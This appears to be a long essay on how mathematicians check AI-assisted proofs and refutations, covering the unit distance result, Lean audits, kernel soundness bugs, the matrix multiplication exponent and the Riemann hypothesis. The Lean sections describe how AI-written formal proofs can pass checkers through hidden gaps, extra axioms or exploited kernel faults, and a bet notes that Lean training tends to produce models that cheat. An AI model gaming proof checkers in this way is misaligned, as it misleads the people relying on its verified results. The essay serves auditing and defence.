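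Some primes split into two such factors. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor from each pair and multiplying them gives a point whose squared distance from the origin is 65, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i. There are four ways to choose, and rotating each result by quarter turns gives all 16 points. With t primes there are 2^t choices.

The numbers a + bi belong to a number field of degree 2, in which two ordinary fractions describe each element. Including √3 gives a field of degree 4, with elements such as a + bi + c√3 + di√3. In a field of degree D, a suitable prime can split into D factors, which form D/2 pairs, so t such primes now give 2^(Dt/2) choices.

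The larger field also requires more points. If the primes are all about size T, the construction uses roughly n = T^(Dt/2) points. Each has about 2^(Dt/2) others at the chosen distance, or n^(log 2/log T). The degree cancels, so the gain depends only on the size of the primes.

Erdős kept the degree at 2 and used more and more primes. Small primes run out, so T had to grow and the gain in the exponent shrank towards zero. OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and let the degree grow, so the gain doesn't shrink.

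Two problems could cancel this gain. The first is that in fields of high degree, numbers may factorise in more than one way, and some choices of factors then don't correspond to any number in the field. To handle this, the proof sorts the choices into classes. At least one class must contain at least an average share of the choices, and comparing the choices within that class gives actual numbers of absolute value 1. The second problem is that the available points may be too sparse.

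Both losses can grow with the degree, so the proof needs an infinite sequence of fields in which each extra degree multiplies them by at most a fixed factor. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to construct such sequences. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna later showed how to make chosen primes split in these fields as well. The gain from the primes can then exceed the losses.

The resulting points lie in a space of many dimensions, but the conjecture is about the plane. In the fields used here, a number with absolute value 1 in one complex coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. The proof can therefore keep only one complex coordinate of each point, which gives points in the plane without losing any unit distances or merging any points.

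Anthropic's Claude Mythos later helped to find an intermediate construction that needs less number theory.

| Construction | Primes | Degree | Pairs at distance 1 | Form of the conjecture it refutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős | More and more | Fixed | n^(1 + c/log log n) | Neither |
| Claude Mythos | More and more | Growing | n^(1 + c/log log log n) | The stronger only |
| OpenAI | Fixed | Growing | n^(1+ε) | Both |

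Nobody could have discovered any of this by experimenting with drawings, because the formula with ε overtakes Erdős's only when n has roughly 100 million digits. That estimate ignores constant factors and uses the best value of ε known in July 2026, about 0.0358.

### How the mathematicians checked it

Lijie Chen ran the model at OpenAI, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked its argument. They then consulted outsiders, including Litt, whom they asked because he was familiar with the Golod–Shafarevich construction.

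The *Remarks* goes further and gives its own proof, which its nine authors wrote before the release. The model's argument needed many primes to split. After reading it, Will Sawin realised that one prime would be enough if the proof used high powers of its factors. The model also used sequences of fields whose degrees grow by factors of three. Alon and colleagues switched to factors of two, which are simpler to write down. In their example, the prime that splits is 101. They also stated their main lemma for any choice of primes and powers, so that others could adapt it.

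Rewriting an argument is a better check than reading it. A reader can miss a gap, but someone who replaces a step has to work out exactly what that step must establish. An error in a replaced step also wouldn't affect the new argument.

The new version is also easier to divide among readers. One lemma shows that a many-dimensional lattice with enough vectors of the right length gives a set of points in the plane with many unit distances. Another uses the sorting argument to produce those vectors. Each has a short proof, and the sequence of fields comes from published theorems. A geometer could check the first lemma while a number theorist checks the rest.

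Melanie Matchett Wood objected that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier work. Missing citations are mainly a problem of credit, but they also make an argument harder to check. Once the group had matched the model's steps to known results, readers could compare those steps with theorems that other mathematicians had already used.

A paper with nine names on it has not necessarily been checked independently nine times. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended a human-written version to the *Annals of Mathematics* if asked for a quick opinion, but he couldn't assess the details. His opinion is good evidence that the result is important, but the evidence that it is correct comes from the people who worked through the number theory. A researcher who sees a list of endorsements should ask which parts each person checked.

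### Why so few people looked for a counterexample

Noga Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about this problem. Most of them apparently tried to prove the conjecture, which Erdős repeatedly said he believed, and nobody had improved on his grid.

The upper limit gave little evidence for the conjecture. It had stood at n^(4/3) since 1984, far above the conjectured answer. Tao explains that it is hard to lower because n^(4/3) is the right answer when a parabola replaces the unit circle, so a better limit would have to use some property that circles have and parabolas lack. Belief in the conjecture therefore rested largely on the failure to find a better construction.

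Gowers had another reason to expect that someone would eventually prove the unit distance conjecture. It implies a conjecture about how many different distances n points must have, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had essentially proved. This was weak evidence, since a false conjecture can have true consequences.

The natural way to look for a counterexample was also discouraging. Sawin explains that replacing the numbers a + bi with any other field of fixed degree gives essentially the same bound as Erdős's grid. That calculation gives no reason to try fields of higher and higher degree. Jacob Tsimerman briefly looked for a counterexample using many fields of limited degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but found that "a very scary dynamic" that often fails.

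Thomas Bloom lists what a person would have needed to find a counterexample: a lot of time for the problem, a willingness to doubt Erdős, faith in other number fields, and knowledge of the relevant theory. Wood thinks the same group of experts would have found one if they had spent as long looking for it as they spent on the model's proof, but they had no reason to assemble without the model's claim.

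The model's reasoning was less committed to the usual belief. Arul Shankar, who read it, reports that a large majority of it went toward constructing a counterexample. One passage suggests that the enormous degree of some point sets might be "a source of possible counterexamples".

In the *Remarks*, Gowers tries to explain why he had found it easier to imagine a machine finding a counterexample than a proof. He measures a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this counterexample, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try fields of growing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers suspects that Guth and Katz's proof would need a much longer series because it combined several surprising ideas.

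An expert who can rebuild most of a proof from a few hints doesn't have to trust the AI's wording and can concentrate on checking the steps they couldn't rebuild.

### What later work adds

If other mathematicians use a method and it keeps working, an error in it becomes less likely. How much less depends on whether they went through the argument again or quoted its conclusion.

The original paper didn't calculate ε, and the version by Alon and colleagues gave about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. To get a useful number, Sawin went through the argument again, made every step explicit and improved many of them, reaching an exponent of 1.014. Working this way made a mistake harder to miss, because every quantity needed a value, not just a vague claim that it was "small enough". The exponent is also below the proven limit of 4/3, which a faulty method could have exceeded.

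Some of the later improvements are much weaker evidence. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) searches for better parameters but starts from Sawin's proof, so any error there would carry over. The web page *Erdős unit distance exponent* marks several records from late May as unverified, including one that treats Sawin's construction as a black box. The Mythos construction is a more useful check because it reaches a weaker result by a more elementary route, and adding the Golod–Shafarevich fields to it recovers OpenAI's full result.

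The method also led to the refutation of the sum-product conjecture, which concerns how many different sums and products can be made from pairs of elements in a set. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has seven different sums and nine different products (counting an element paired with itself), while {1, 2, 4, 8} has ten sums and seven products. The conjecture says that for a large set of n numbers, the two counts can't both be well below n². More precisely, at least one must be n^(2−o(1)) or more.

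In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) built arbitrarily large sets of n real numbers with at most n^(2−c) distinct pairwise sums and at most n^(2−c) distinct pairwise products, for a fixed c above zero. They took a set with few products and a set with few sums from a field of high degree, and multiplied each element of one by each element of the other. People found almost all of this proof, using GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board. The model also suggested a short argument for one lemma.

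The refutation requires the degree of the fields to grow with the size of the set, so the conjecture may still be true for whole numbers, which were Erdős's main interest.

The sum-product proof supports the unit distance proof only indirectly. Both rely on infinite sequences of fields whose points don't become too sparse, and both show that letting the degree grow can break a bound that looked safe. But the sum-product proof doesn't use the unit distance theorem or the step that makes chosen primes split, so its result would still hold even if that step had been wrong.

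Further proofs of the sum-product result soon followed. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) ran the model eight times without web access. Seven runs produced correct proofs, which Huang checked, and in the eighth the model reported a gap it couldn't close. Two of the seven used a noticeably different construction. This makes an error in the result less likely, although all the proofs start from the same known theorem about fields. The runs are weaker evidence of the model's reliability on open questions, because the prompt stated that the theorem was true and that mathematicians had accepted it.

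### Review by several models

In *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is false* (September 2026), Lai, Lim and Ren used models from OpenAI and Anthropic both to find a counterexample and to review it. The conjecture was that we can write every continuous function made by joining pieces of polynomials using maxima and minima of finitely many polynomials. For example, |x| equals x on one side of zero and −x on the other, and we can write it as the larger of x and −x.

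Their counterexample is a function of 30 variables, the entries of two symmetric 5 × 5 matrices. If it could be written with maxima and minima, the signs of some finite list of polynomials of degree at most two would determine its sign. But for any such list, there are two points where each polynomial has the same sign at both, while the function is positive at one and zero at the other.

Models from both companies proposed arguments and criticised each other's. Some reviewers weren't shown earlier verdicts, so that they wouldn't repeat them. Some investigators received only the problem statement. Another model assigned the tasks and decided when to change direction. A shared record separated proved results from failed attempts. Programs repeated the algebraic checks whenever an argument changed.

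These are sensible precautions, but Lai and colleagues don't report how many errors the reviewers caught or missed, so we can't calculate how much the reviewers' approval should raise our confidence. Models from different companies also often share errors. The main reasons to believe the result are that its proof is short enough for people to check and that a proof assistant accepted it.

The team chose a counterexample with 30 variables because the smaller ones it had, some with as few as five, are harder for a person to verify. Anyone who asks an AI system for a counterexample might likewise ask for the easiest one to check, even if it is larger.

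### Whether a machine author should change how we read

In November 2025 the mathematician Timothy Chow argued on the Lean community's forum that once people have properly vetted an argument, "its origin doesn't matter". A rule that took origin into account would need a clear line between human and machine proofs, but Chow pointed out in the same discussion that mathematicians have published proofs with substantial computer help for decades (Zulip Chat Archive, *Discussion*, 2025).

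Emily Riehl, whose talk had prompted the discussion, wanted to hold machine proofs to a higher standard than human ones by requiring a formal version that a proof assistant has checked. She reasoned that human authors usually know more than they write down. They can often fill a gap when asked, and their theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. A machine's text may have no such knowledge behind it.

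Chow came to think that a double standard might not be so bad, but warned that a strict rule would encourage people to hide their use of AI. The two positions are compatible if we distinguish unchecked arguments from checked ones. An argument's origin is evidence of how likely it is to be wrong, and so of how much checking it needs, but it adds very little once someone has checked the argument thoroughly.

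Fluent writing may also make checking less reliable. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg worry that mathematicians, who learned to review proofs by reading other people's, may look at the overall strategy and assume that a competent author got the routine passages right. A language model can write those passages in the same confident style and still make a mistake anywhere. Tanswell and Berg add that as models improve, errors will become rarer and readers less alert to them.

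Readers can respond with checks that don't depend on style, such as looking up every cited theorem in its source, or covering the proof of a lemma and trying to prove it themselves. Even if readers become less alert, fewer wrong proofs may get through if the model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose 50 of a model's 100 arguments are wrong, and readers accept all the correct ones but miss the errors in a tenth of the wrong ones. They accept 55 arguments, of which about 9% are wrong. If a better model gets only five of 100 wrong, and readers now miss three in ten of those, about 1.6% of the accepted arguments are wrong. These figures are invented, but they show that accepted results can become more reliable even when readers are less careful.

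Tanswell and Berg's most ambitious claim is that a language model's proofs can never give "proper mathematical justification", however reliable the model becomes. A model learns from finitely many examples, which fit many different rules. It might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof. A perfect record can't rule this out, so it shows only that a proof is very probably correct, just as some tests show only that a number is very probably prime.

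The same seems to be true of people, who also learn from finitely many examples. Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely diverge in this way. That is a good reason to trust an unchecked human proof more than an unchecked machine proof, but a much weaker one once someone has checked the argument. Tanswell and Berg accept that a checked proof could in principle provide the justification they want, but consider this "largely a mirage" for proofs of considerable complexity.

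The unit distance proof suggests that they are too pessimistic. The rewritten version is a few pages long and requires a semester or two of graduate number theory. A reader who follows it doesn't need to know what rules the model learned, because the proof no longer depends on the model. A much longer argument that nobody can simplify would support their case better.

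## Relying on a proof checked by computer

A proof assistant can check a formal version of an argument that is too long for anyone to read. The reader then has to trust the program and understand the theorem that the argument proves.

### How a proof assistant works

Formal proofs used to take so much work that few people wrote them. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and took 11 days.

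Readers can skip nearly all of those lines because Lean separates writing a proof from checking it. Most of the program helps authors write proofs, for example by searching for missing steps, and a mistake there should do no harm. This part turns the author's text into a fully detailed proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks every step against fixed rules. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean counts a theorem as proved only if the kernel accepts it.

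The toy conjecture that n² + n + 41 is always prime has a short refutation in Lean:

```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 < n ∧ ∀ k, k ∣ n → k = 1 ∨ k = n

theorem toy_false : ¬ ∀ n : Nat, IsPrime (n * n + n + 41) := by
  intro h
  have h40 := (h 40).2 41 (by decide)
  omega
```

The first two lines define a prime as a number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. The line that begins with "theorem" states that not every whole number n makes n × n + n + 41 prime. Everything after "by" is the proof. It assumes the conjecture, applies it to n = 40 with the divisor 41, and reaches a contradiction because 41 is neither 1 nor 1,681.

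The kernel guarantees that the statement follows from the definition, but not that the definition is right. If the author had left out "∨ k = n", no number would count as prime, because every number divides itself. The same three-line proof would still pass, but the theorem would no longer be about primes. So a reader can skip the proof but has to read the lines above it.

### Auditing a formal proof

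Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that AI-written code needs several tests before the claim in the post's title means much. A computer can run most of these tests.

The audit starts with compiling the code, which means running Lean on all the files to see whether it reports errors. AI-written code could in theory delete files while it compiles, so a cautious reader runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage anything else. Compiling a large proof can also take a lot of memory. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

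Next, the reader looks for gaps. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved, and the file will still compile, normally with a warning. But in the forum discussion that Rute started, one contributor recalls that some proofs in the 2025 paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system, were invalid because an old version of Lean had sometimes filled a step with "sorry" without a warning.

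The command `#print axioms` would have exposed those gaps, because it lists every assumption behind a theorem, including any "sorry". Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. Roughly, they let us treat statements that imply each other as equal, choose an element from any non-empty collection, and treat related objects as equal when we group them. Any other axiom in the list needs an explanation. An author could add the conclusion as an axiom, or add axioms that contradict each other, and the kernel would accept a worthless proof.

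An extra axiom can also be legitimate, such as one that states a published theorem nobody has formalised yet. The result is then conditional on that theorem, and Rute thinks each such axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A change in the list of axioms isn't always suspicious. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem that gained a standard axiom between two releases of Lean only because the newer release used a different proof of a library fact.

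The fourth step is to run an independent checker, in case the kernel has a fault. Lean can export the finished proof as a data file, which contains no executable code, and separately written programs can check it, such as nanoda, which is written in Rust. A program called Comparator also compares the theorem with a "challenge file", in which someone the reader trusts has written the intended statement without a proof.

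Finally, a person has to read the statement and its definitions, which may be far longer than those for the toy conjecture. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, Lean's main library. It also makes sense to check that the code contains the main theorem. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October, Xena found around 38 whose code did not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

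In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested these steps on seven small files, all of which compiled. One was a genuine proof that 2 + 2 = 4, five appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the other classified 1 as prime.

| Flaw | Files | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading definition or type | 3 | Only reading the statement and definitions |
| Extra axiom or unproved gap | 2 | The list of axioms |
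| Proof that skipped the kernel | 1 | Checking the finished proof again |

A successful audit doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof of an OpenAI result about fluid flow doesn't follow the written proof. Someone who only needs the theorem can rely on the Lean version, but someone who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step separately.

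### Faults in the checker

A fault in the kernel can do as much harm as contradictory axioms. In July 2026, such a fault led to a false refutation of a famous conjecture.

The Collatz conjecture is that a simple procedure always reaches 1. The procedure halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found a starting number that fails. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" written with AI help. It had no gaps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

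De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel dropped some parts of certain complicated definitions without checking them. The old version of nanoda did check those parts but had an unrelated fault, and Kumar's proof exploited both faults. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction, and the Lean team had a fix an hour after he reported it. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), the exploit could also get past Comparator.

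Lawrence Paulson, who writes about proof assistants on the blog Machine Logic, doubted that independent checkers were worthwhile. He wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that a search with a specialised AI had found several more kernel faults, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. But nanoda also accepted an invalid proof that exploited a later fault, according to Lean's release notes. A second checker helps, but its errors aren't fully independent of the kernel's.

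Errors outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with Lean's blue checkmarks beside it. The proof exploited a fault in how Lean cuts up text, which affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1.

Lean's developers responded by building checkers that come with their own proofs. Joachim Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote one of these checkers, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. This proof also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be flawed even when the software follows it correctly.

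This is partly circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A fault in the compiler that turned con-leche into machine code could also make it go wrong, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and to prove that the translation follows the same method. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, considers it very unlikely that both versions share a compiler fault.

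In 2026, two people who work on formal methods publicly bet $256 on whether these defences will be enough. One expects that within a year somebody will post an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but is flawed, and that experienced Lean programmers who examine it will need at least 48 hours to discover the flaw. The flaw could be in the software or in the formal statement.

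The bettor who expects this argues that AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. The other bettor agrees that models will find more faults, but thinks exploits are brittle. Lean programmers can examine an exported proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel often fails when someone tries to display the proof or write it out again, as happened with the false Collatz proof.

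Both positions seem reasonable, and we can infer little about the probability from the small stakes. As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean without being asked. The practical lesson for a researcher with a surprising formal proof is to use current versions of several checkers and wait a few days before doing anything irreversible.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

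OpenAI's proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is exactly 9/4 contradicts expert expectation more strongly than almost any other result of 2026. The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices (grids of numbers) uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the answer, or n³ in all.

The standard method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that eight were necessary, but found a way to do it with seven. We can split larger n × n matrices into four blocks each and apply his method to the blocks repeatedly. Each time n doubles, the number of multiplications then grows sevenfold instead of eightfold. For n = 1,024, or ten doublings, that is about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion.

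The number of operations in Strassen's method for multiplying two n × n matrices grows as about n^2.81. The exponent ω is the lowest power that methods can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries. By 2024 researchers had brought the upper bound on ω down to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2.

The evidence for ω = 2 was thin. Lower bounds had barely moved, and the best ones showed only that we need at least a constant multiple of n² multiplications, such as 2.5n². That is consistent with ω = 2 but gives no reason to believe it. According to the problem page *Matrix Multiplication*, a 2015 result also showed that even broad generalisations of the leading method for upper bounds couldn't get below about 2.3078. The page still listed 2 as the running conjecture in August 2026.

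On 2 October OpenAI released a proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is at most 9/4 for matrices of complex numbers. Specialists responded by proving it again. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) lists an independent proof by Rafael Pass, an extension of the key step by Houxi Lü, and a proof by Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam that covers every field (a number system in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide). By 27 October, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) had also given an explicit algorithm.

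None of this contradicted the experts, because an exponent of at most 9/4 could still be 2. Amanov and colleagues showed that this kind of argument can't improve on 9/4, but another kind might have. The contradiction depends entirely on the lower bound that OpenAI released on 24 November, so the October re-proofs don't help us check it.

The lower bound has to rule out every faster algorithm, and the 111-page paper does this by contradiction. It considers networks of small components, each reading at most three bits, that test whether all the words in a list are different. Companion papers prove that such networks can't be smaller than a certain limit. An algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 could be used to compress the networks repeatedly until their size fell below that limit, so no such algorithm exists.

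The paper also states that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n × n matrices of any size. For n = 10,000 this is 500 million, twice the old bound of 2.5n². For matrices smaller than about 625 × 625, the old bound is stronger.

OpenAI formalised the value of the exponent in Lean. Maier read the challenge file and found it short and readable. The file defines programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts one unit for each operation, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. The theorem is that the exponent for these programs is 9/4 over every field.

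The written theorem also allows programs to divide, which the formal one doesn't. This matters little for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions doesn't change it over an infinite field, such as the real or complex numbers. But anyone who wants the n^(9/4)/2 bound itself has to rely on the written argument. That argument deserves a closer reading than the formal part, since OpenAI had to withdraw three unformalised papers from the same collection after someone found a sign error.

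### The Riemann hypothesis

Four days before the lower bound, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. This time the result matched what most experts believed. The Riemann zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

The formal statement is only a line or two long and was already in Mathlib. Specialists had examined it long before there was a proof to check. In December 2025, Elliot Glazer remarked in the discussion Rute started that people had scrutinised the statement thoroughly.

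Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks on the day of the release:

| Time (UTC), 20 November | Result |
|---|---|
| 16:43 | All 175,187 modules compile without errors |
| 18:17 | Lean's kernel accepts every module again |
| 19:05 | nanoda accepts the exported proof |
| 21:19 | con-leche accepts the proof and confirms that its theorems match the challenge file |
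| 21:55 | lean4lean, another independent checker, accepts every module |

The proof uses only the three standard axioms. The exported file is about 62 gigabytes, but con-leche took just over three minutes to check it on a large machine. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one type of definition in the proof. A reader who sees only "failed" should find out whether the checker rejected a step or couldn't process it.

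Alpöge's proof used Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the text-cutting fault. That made the outside checks more valuable, because a program written in Rust is unlikely to share a mistake in Lean's text functions.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines and produced the same exported file. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis.

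The release also covers related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's code includes its own statements for these, so people had not had years to read them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In two of them, replacing a "less than" sign with "less than or equal to" would include genuine zeros that make the claim false.

On 25 November a version of about 76,000 lines appeared, more than 200 times shorter than the original. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that computer checks had confirmed this version too. It added little to the certainty that the hypothesis is true, but specialists who want to know why it is true could now realistically study the proof.

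### Whether agreement with experts changed the checking

The lower bound for matrix multiplication was the more surprising result, yet it seems to have been checked less than the Riemann proof, whose conclusion people already believed. The Riemann proof had been through several checkers within hours. Six days after the lower bound appeared, Maier had found no report of anyone outside OpenAI running Comparator on it, and no public assessment by a specialist. Scott Aaronson and William Gasarch had both blogged about the result by early December, but their posts discussed the theorem and did not audit it.

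Agreement with experts probably doesn't explain the difference. The Riemann hypothesis is much more famous, and its statement was already in Mathlib. The Riemann result also came out first, so the people with the right machines and skills were already busy when the lower bound appeared. OpenAI's result was one of hundreds in a collection. Length doesn't explain much, since both statements are short.

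The Collatz case suggests the opposite, because that "disproof" contradicted what people expected and somebody isolated the fault within three days. But Kumar's proof was also an obvious target for anyone interested in Lean's security, so we can't tell from it how much the surprise mattered.

Whatever caused the difference, an extra check was more useful for the surprising result. Suppose passing an audit has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. Someone who was 95% sure of the Riemann hypothesis before the audit should be more than 99.999% sure afterward. Someone who gave ω > 2 a 1% chance should now be about 99% sure of it. A second independent audit of the same quality would cut the remaining doubt about ω from about one in 100 to about one in a million, but would hardly change anyone's confidence in the Riemann hypothesis.

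A mistake would also have had different consequences. If the Riemann proof had been faulty, most mathematicians would still have believed the hypothesis for the reasons they had before, whereas an error in the proof of the lower bound would have left them with no strong reason to think that ω was greater than 2.

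## How acceptance time varied with ease of checking

Outsiders confirmed the Jacobian counterexample within hours, but six days after the lower bound for matrix multiplication appeared, Maier found no report of an outside check. Specialists may accept a refutation sooner when it is easier to check, but testing that idea requires dating their acceptance, which is hard.

### Dating acceptance

Acceptance time runs from the public announcement of a result until specialists treat it as settled. Specialists don't announce when they reach that point, so we rely on events that leave a record, such as someone outside the team repeating the calculation or working through the argument, or a respected specialist endorsing the result in public. Journal publication is the easiest event to date, but its date also depends on how busy the journal and its referees were.

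These events can be years apart. Hales's proof of Kepler's conjecture took seven years to be accepted if we count to publication, or sixteen if we count to the formal check. In *Formal Proof*, Gonthier suggests only that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem "perhaps" died down with their later book and the new proof of 1995, 19 years after the original.

The starting date can be just as unclear. When OpenAI announced the unit distance result on 20 May 2026, outside mathematicians had already checked the proof in private and written a companion paper, so counting from the announcement gives an acceptance time of zero.

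Quickly accepted results can also be wrong. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) discusses "proofs" that mathematicians accepted but that later turned out to be fundamentally wrong.

### A counterexample with 21 terms

The unit conjecture is about group rings. In a group we can only do one move after another, but in a group ring we can also add moves together and multiply them by numbers. The letter A, for example, has one symmetry besides doing nothing, a reflection r. Reflecting twice is the same as doing nothing, so r² = 1. In its group ring, (2 + r) × (2 − r)/3 = (4 − r²)/3 = 1. So 2 + r has an inverse, even though it is a sum of two terms.

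In 1940 the algebraist Graham Higman conjectured that only single terms, such as 7a, have inverses in groups where repeating a move never leads back to the start, unless the move is doing nothing.

Opinion on the conjecture was mixed. Irving Kaplansky made it famous, but Dawid Kielak of Oxford told Quanta Magazine (*Mathematician Disproves 80-Year-Old Algebra Conjecture*) that there is no particular reason to think Kaplansky believed it. Sweeping claims about all groups tend to be false, but decades without a counterexample led people to suspect that this one held for some underlying reason. Wolfgang Lück tried hard to derive it from a deeper conjecture.

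On 22 February 2021, Giles Gardam, a postdoctoral researcher at Münster, announced a counterexample to the unit conjecture in the last minutes of an online talk. Gardam said that a computer search had found it but declined to explain how the search worked. Readers could check the counterexample without knowing this. *A counterexample to the unit conjecture for group rings* (Gardam, 2021) gives an element with 21 terms whose inverse also has 21. The coefficients come from a number system in which 1 + 1 = 0, so identical terms cancel in pairs. A reader can multiply out the 441 products and confirm that 440 of them cancel, leaving 1. The paper also contains a short proof that people can follow without a computer.

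By June, *More Counterexamples to the Unit Conjecture for Group Rings* (Murray, 2021) had reported 18 solutions related to Gardam's, found by a simple search, and had extended the result to a number system for every prime. The code repository *Kaplansky units counterexample* repeats the original calculation in GAP, an algebra program. The *Annals of Mathematics* published Gardam's paper in November. *Formalizing Gardam's disproof of a "Kaplansky Conjecture"* (Gadgil, 2022) didn't announce a formal proof in Lean until May 2022, so that proof can't be what convinced people.

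### A long proof from another field

The Connes embedding conjecture (separate from Connes's rigidity conjecture) dates from 1976 and states, roughly, that finite grids of numbers can approximate certain infinite ones as closely as we like. Many mathematicians assumed it was true. In January 2020, five computer scientists posted a 165-page proof of a theorem about the limits of computation, and a long chain of implications from that theorem showed that the conjecture is false.

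Quanta Magazine's *Graced With Knowledge, Mathematicians Seek to Understand* reports that in April operator algebraists were already treating the conjecture as refuted, although most of the proof used methods unfamiliar to them. Those who understood it were organising seminars for the rest. Vern Paulsen of the University of Waterloo said "we have a lot of catching up to do". The article doesn't show that any operator algebraist had checked all 165 pages, and many were probably relying on the computer scientists.

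Distrust of machines doesn't explain the delay, because people wrote this proof, and they were planning lectures to explain it. The unit distance argument came from a machine but quickly attracted competent readers, perhaps because it was only a few pages long. Length and unfamiliar methods therefore seem to slow readers down more than machine authorship does.

### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 the chess writers Kling and Horwitz judged that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops by reaching a certain position in a corner. Every authority since then had agreed, according to John Roycroft's article *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983) in EG, a magazine about chess endings.

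Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories tested this verdict with a computer called BELLE. Programs of this kind work backwards from positions that the bishops' side, say White, has already won. They mark every position from which White can move to a winning one, and every position in which all of Black's moves lead to one, and repeat this until there is nothing left to mark. Five pieces can stand on 64 squares in at most 64⁵ ways, or about a billion.

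Apart from some exceptional short draws, the bishops always win, even against the 1851 defence. The win can take 66 moves, or possibly 67, without a capture. The rules let a player claim a draw after 50 such moves, and chess's governing body later raised that limit in this ending for some years.

Playing through one winning game doesn't prove the result, because Black might have had a better defence. Roycroft therefore asked Thompson for output that also listed the alternative moves at each turn. He was able to divide the win into five phases using ten of these listings. Roycroft warned that computers in unexplored territory "should not be trusted blindly" but found the demonstration convincing.

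Roycroft may have been easier to convince than one would expect after 132 years of agreement, because he had already shown in 1972 that the bishops could force Black out of the corner, though Black seemed able to take up a similar position in another corner.

### Comparing the cases

The table covers refutations only. "Not dated" means that there is no clear record of when the event happened.

| Refuted belief | Announced | Belief beforehand | What outsiders had to check | First outside confirmation | General acceptance |
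|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pólya's conjecture | 1958 | Specialists had reason to doubt it | Large computation | About two years | Not dated |
| A knight can hold off two bishops | 1983 | Agreed since 1851 | Large computation | Not dated | A leading specialist endorsed the refutation at once |
| Mertens's conjecture | 1985 | Most experts doubted it | Large computation | Not dated | Not dated |
| Connes embedding conjecture | January 2020 | Many assumed it | 165-page argument | Not dated | About three months |
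| Unit conjecture | February 2021 | Mixed | Explicit object | Four months at most | Nine months at most |
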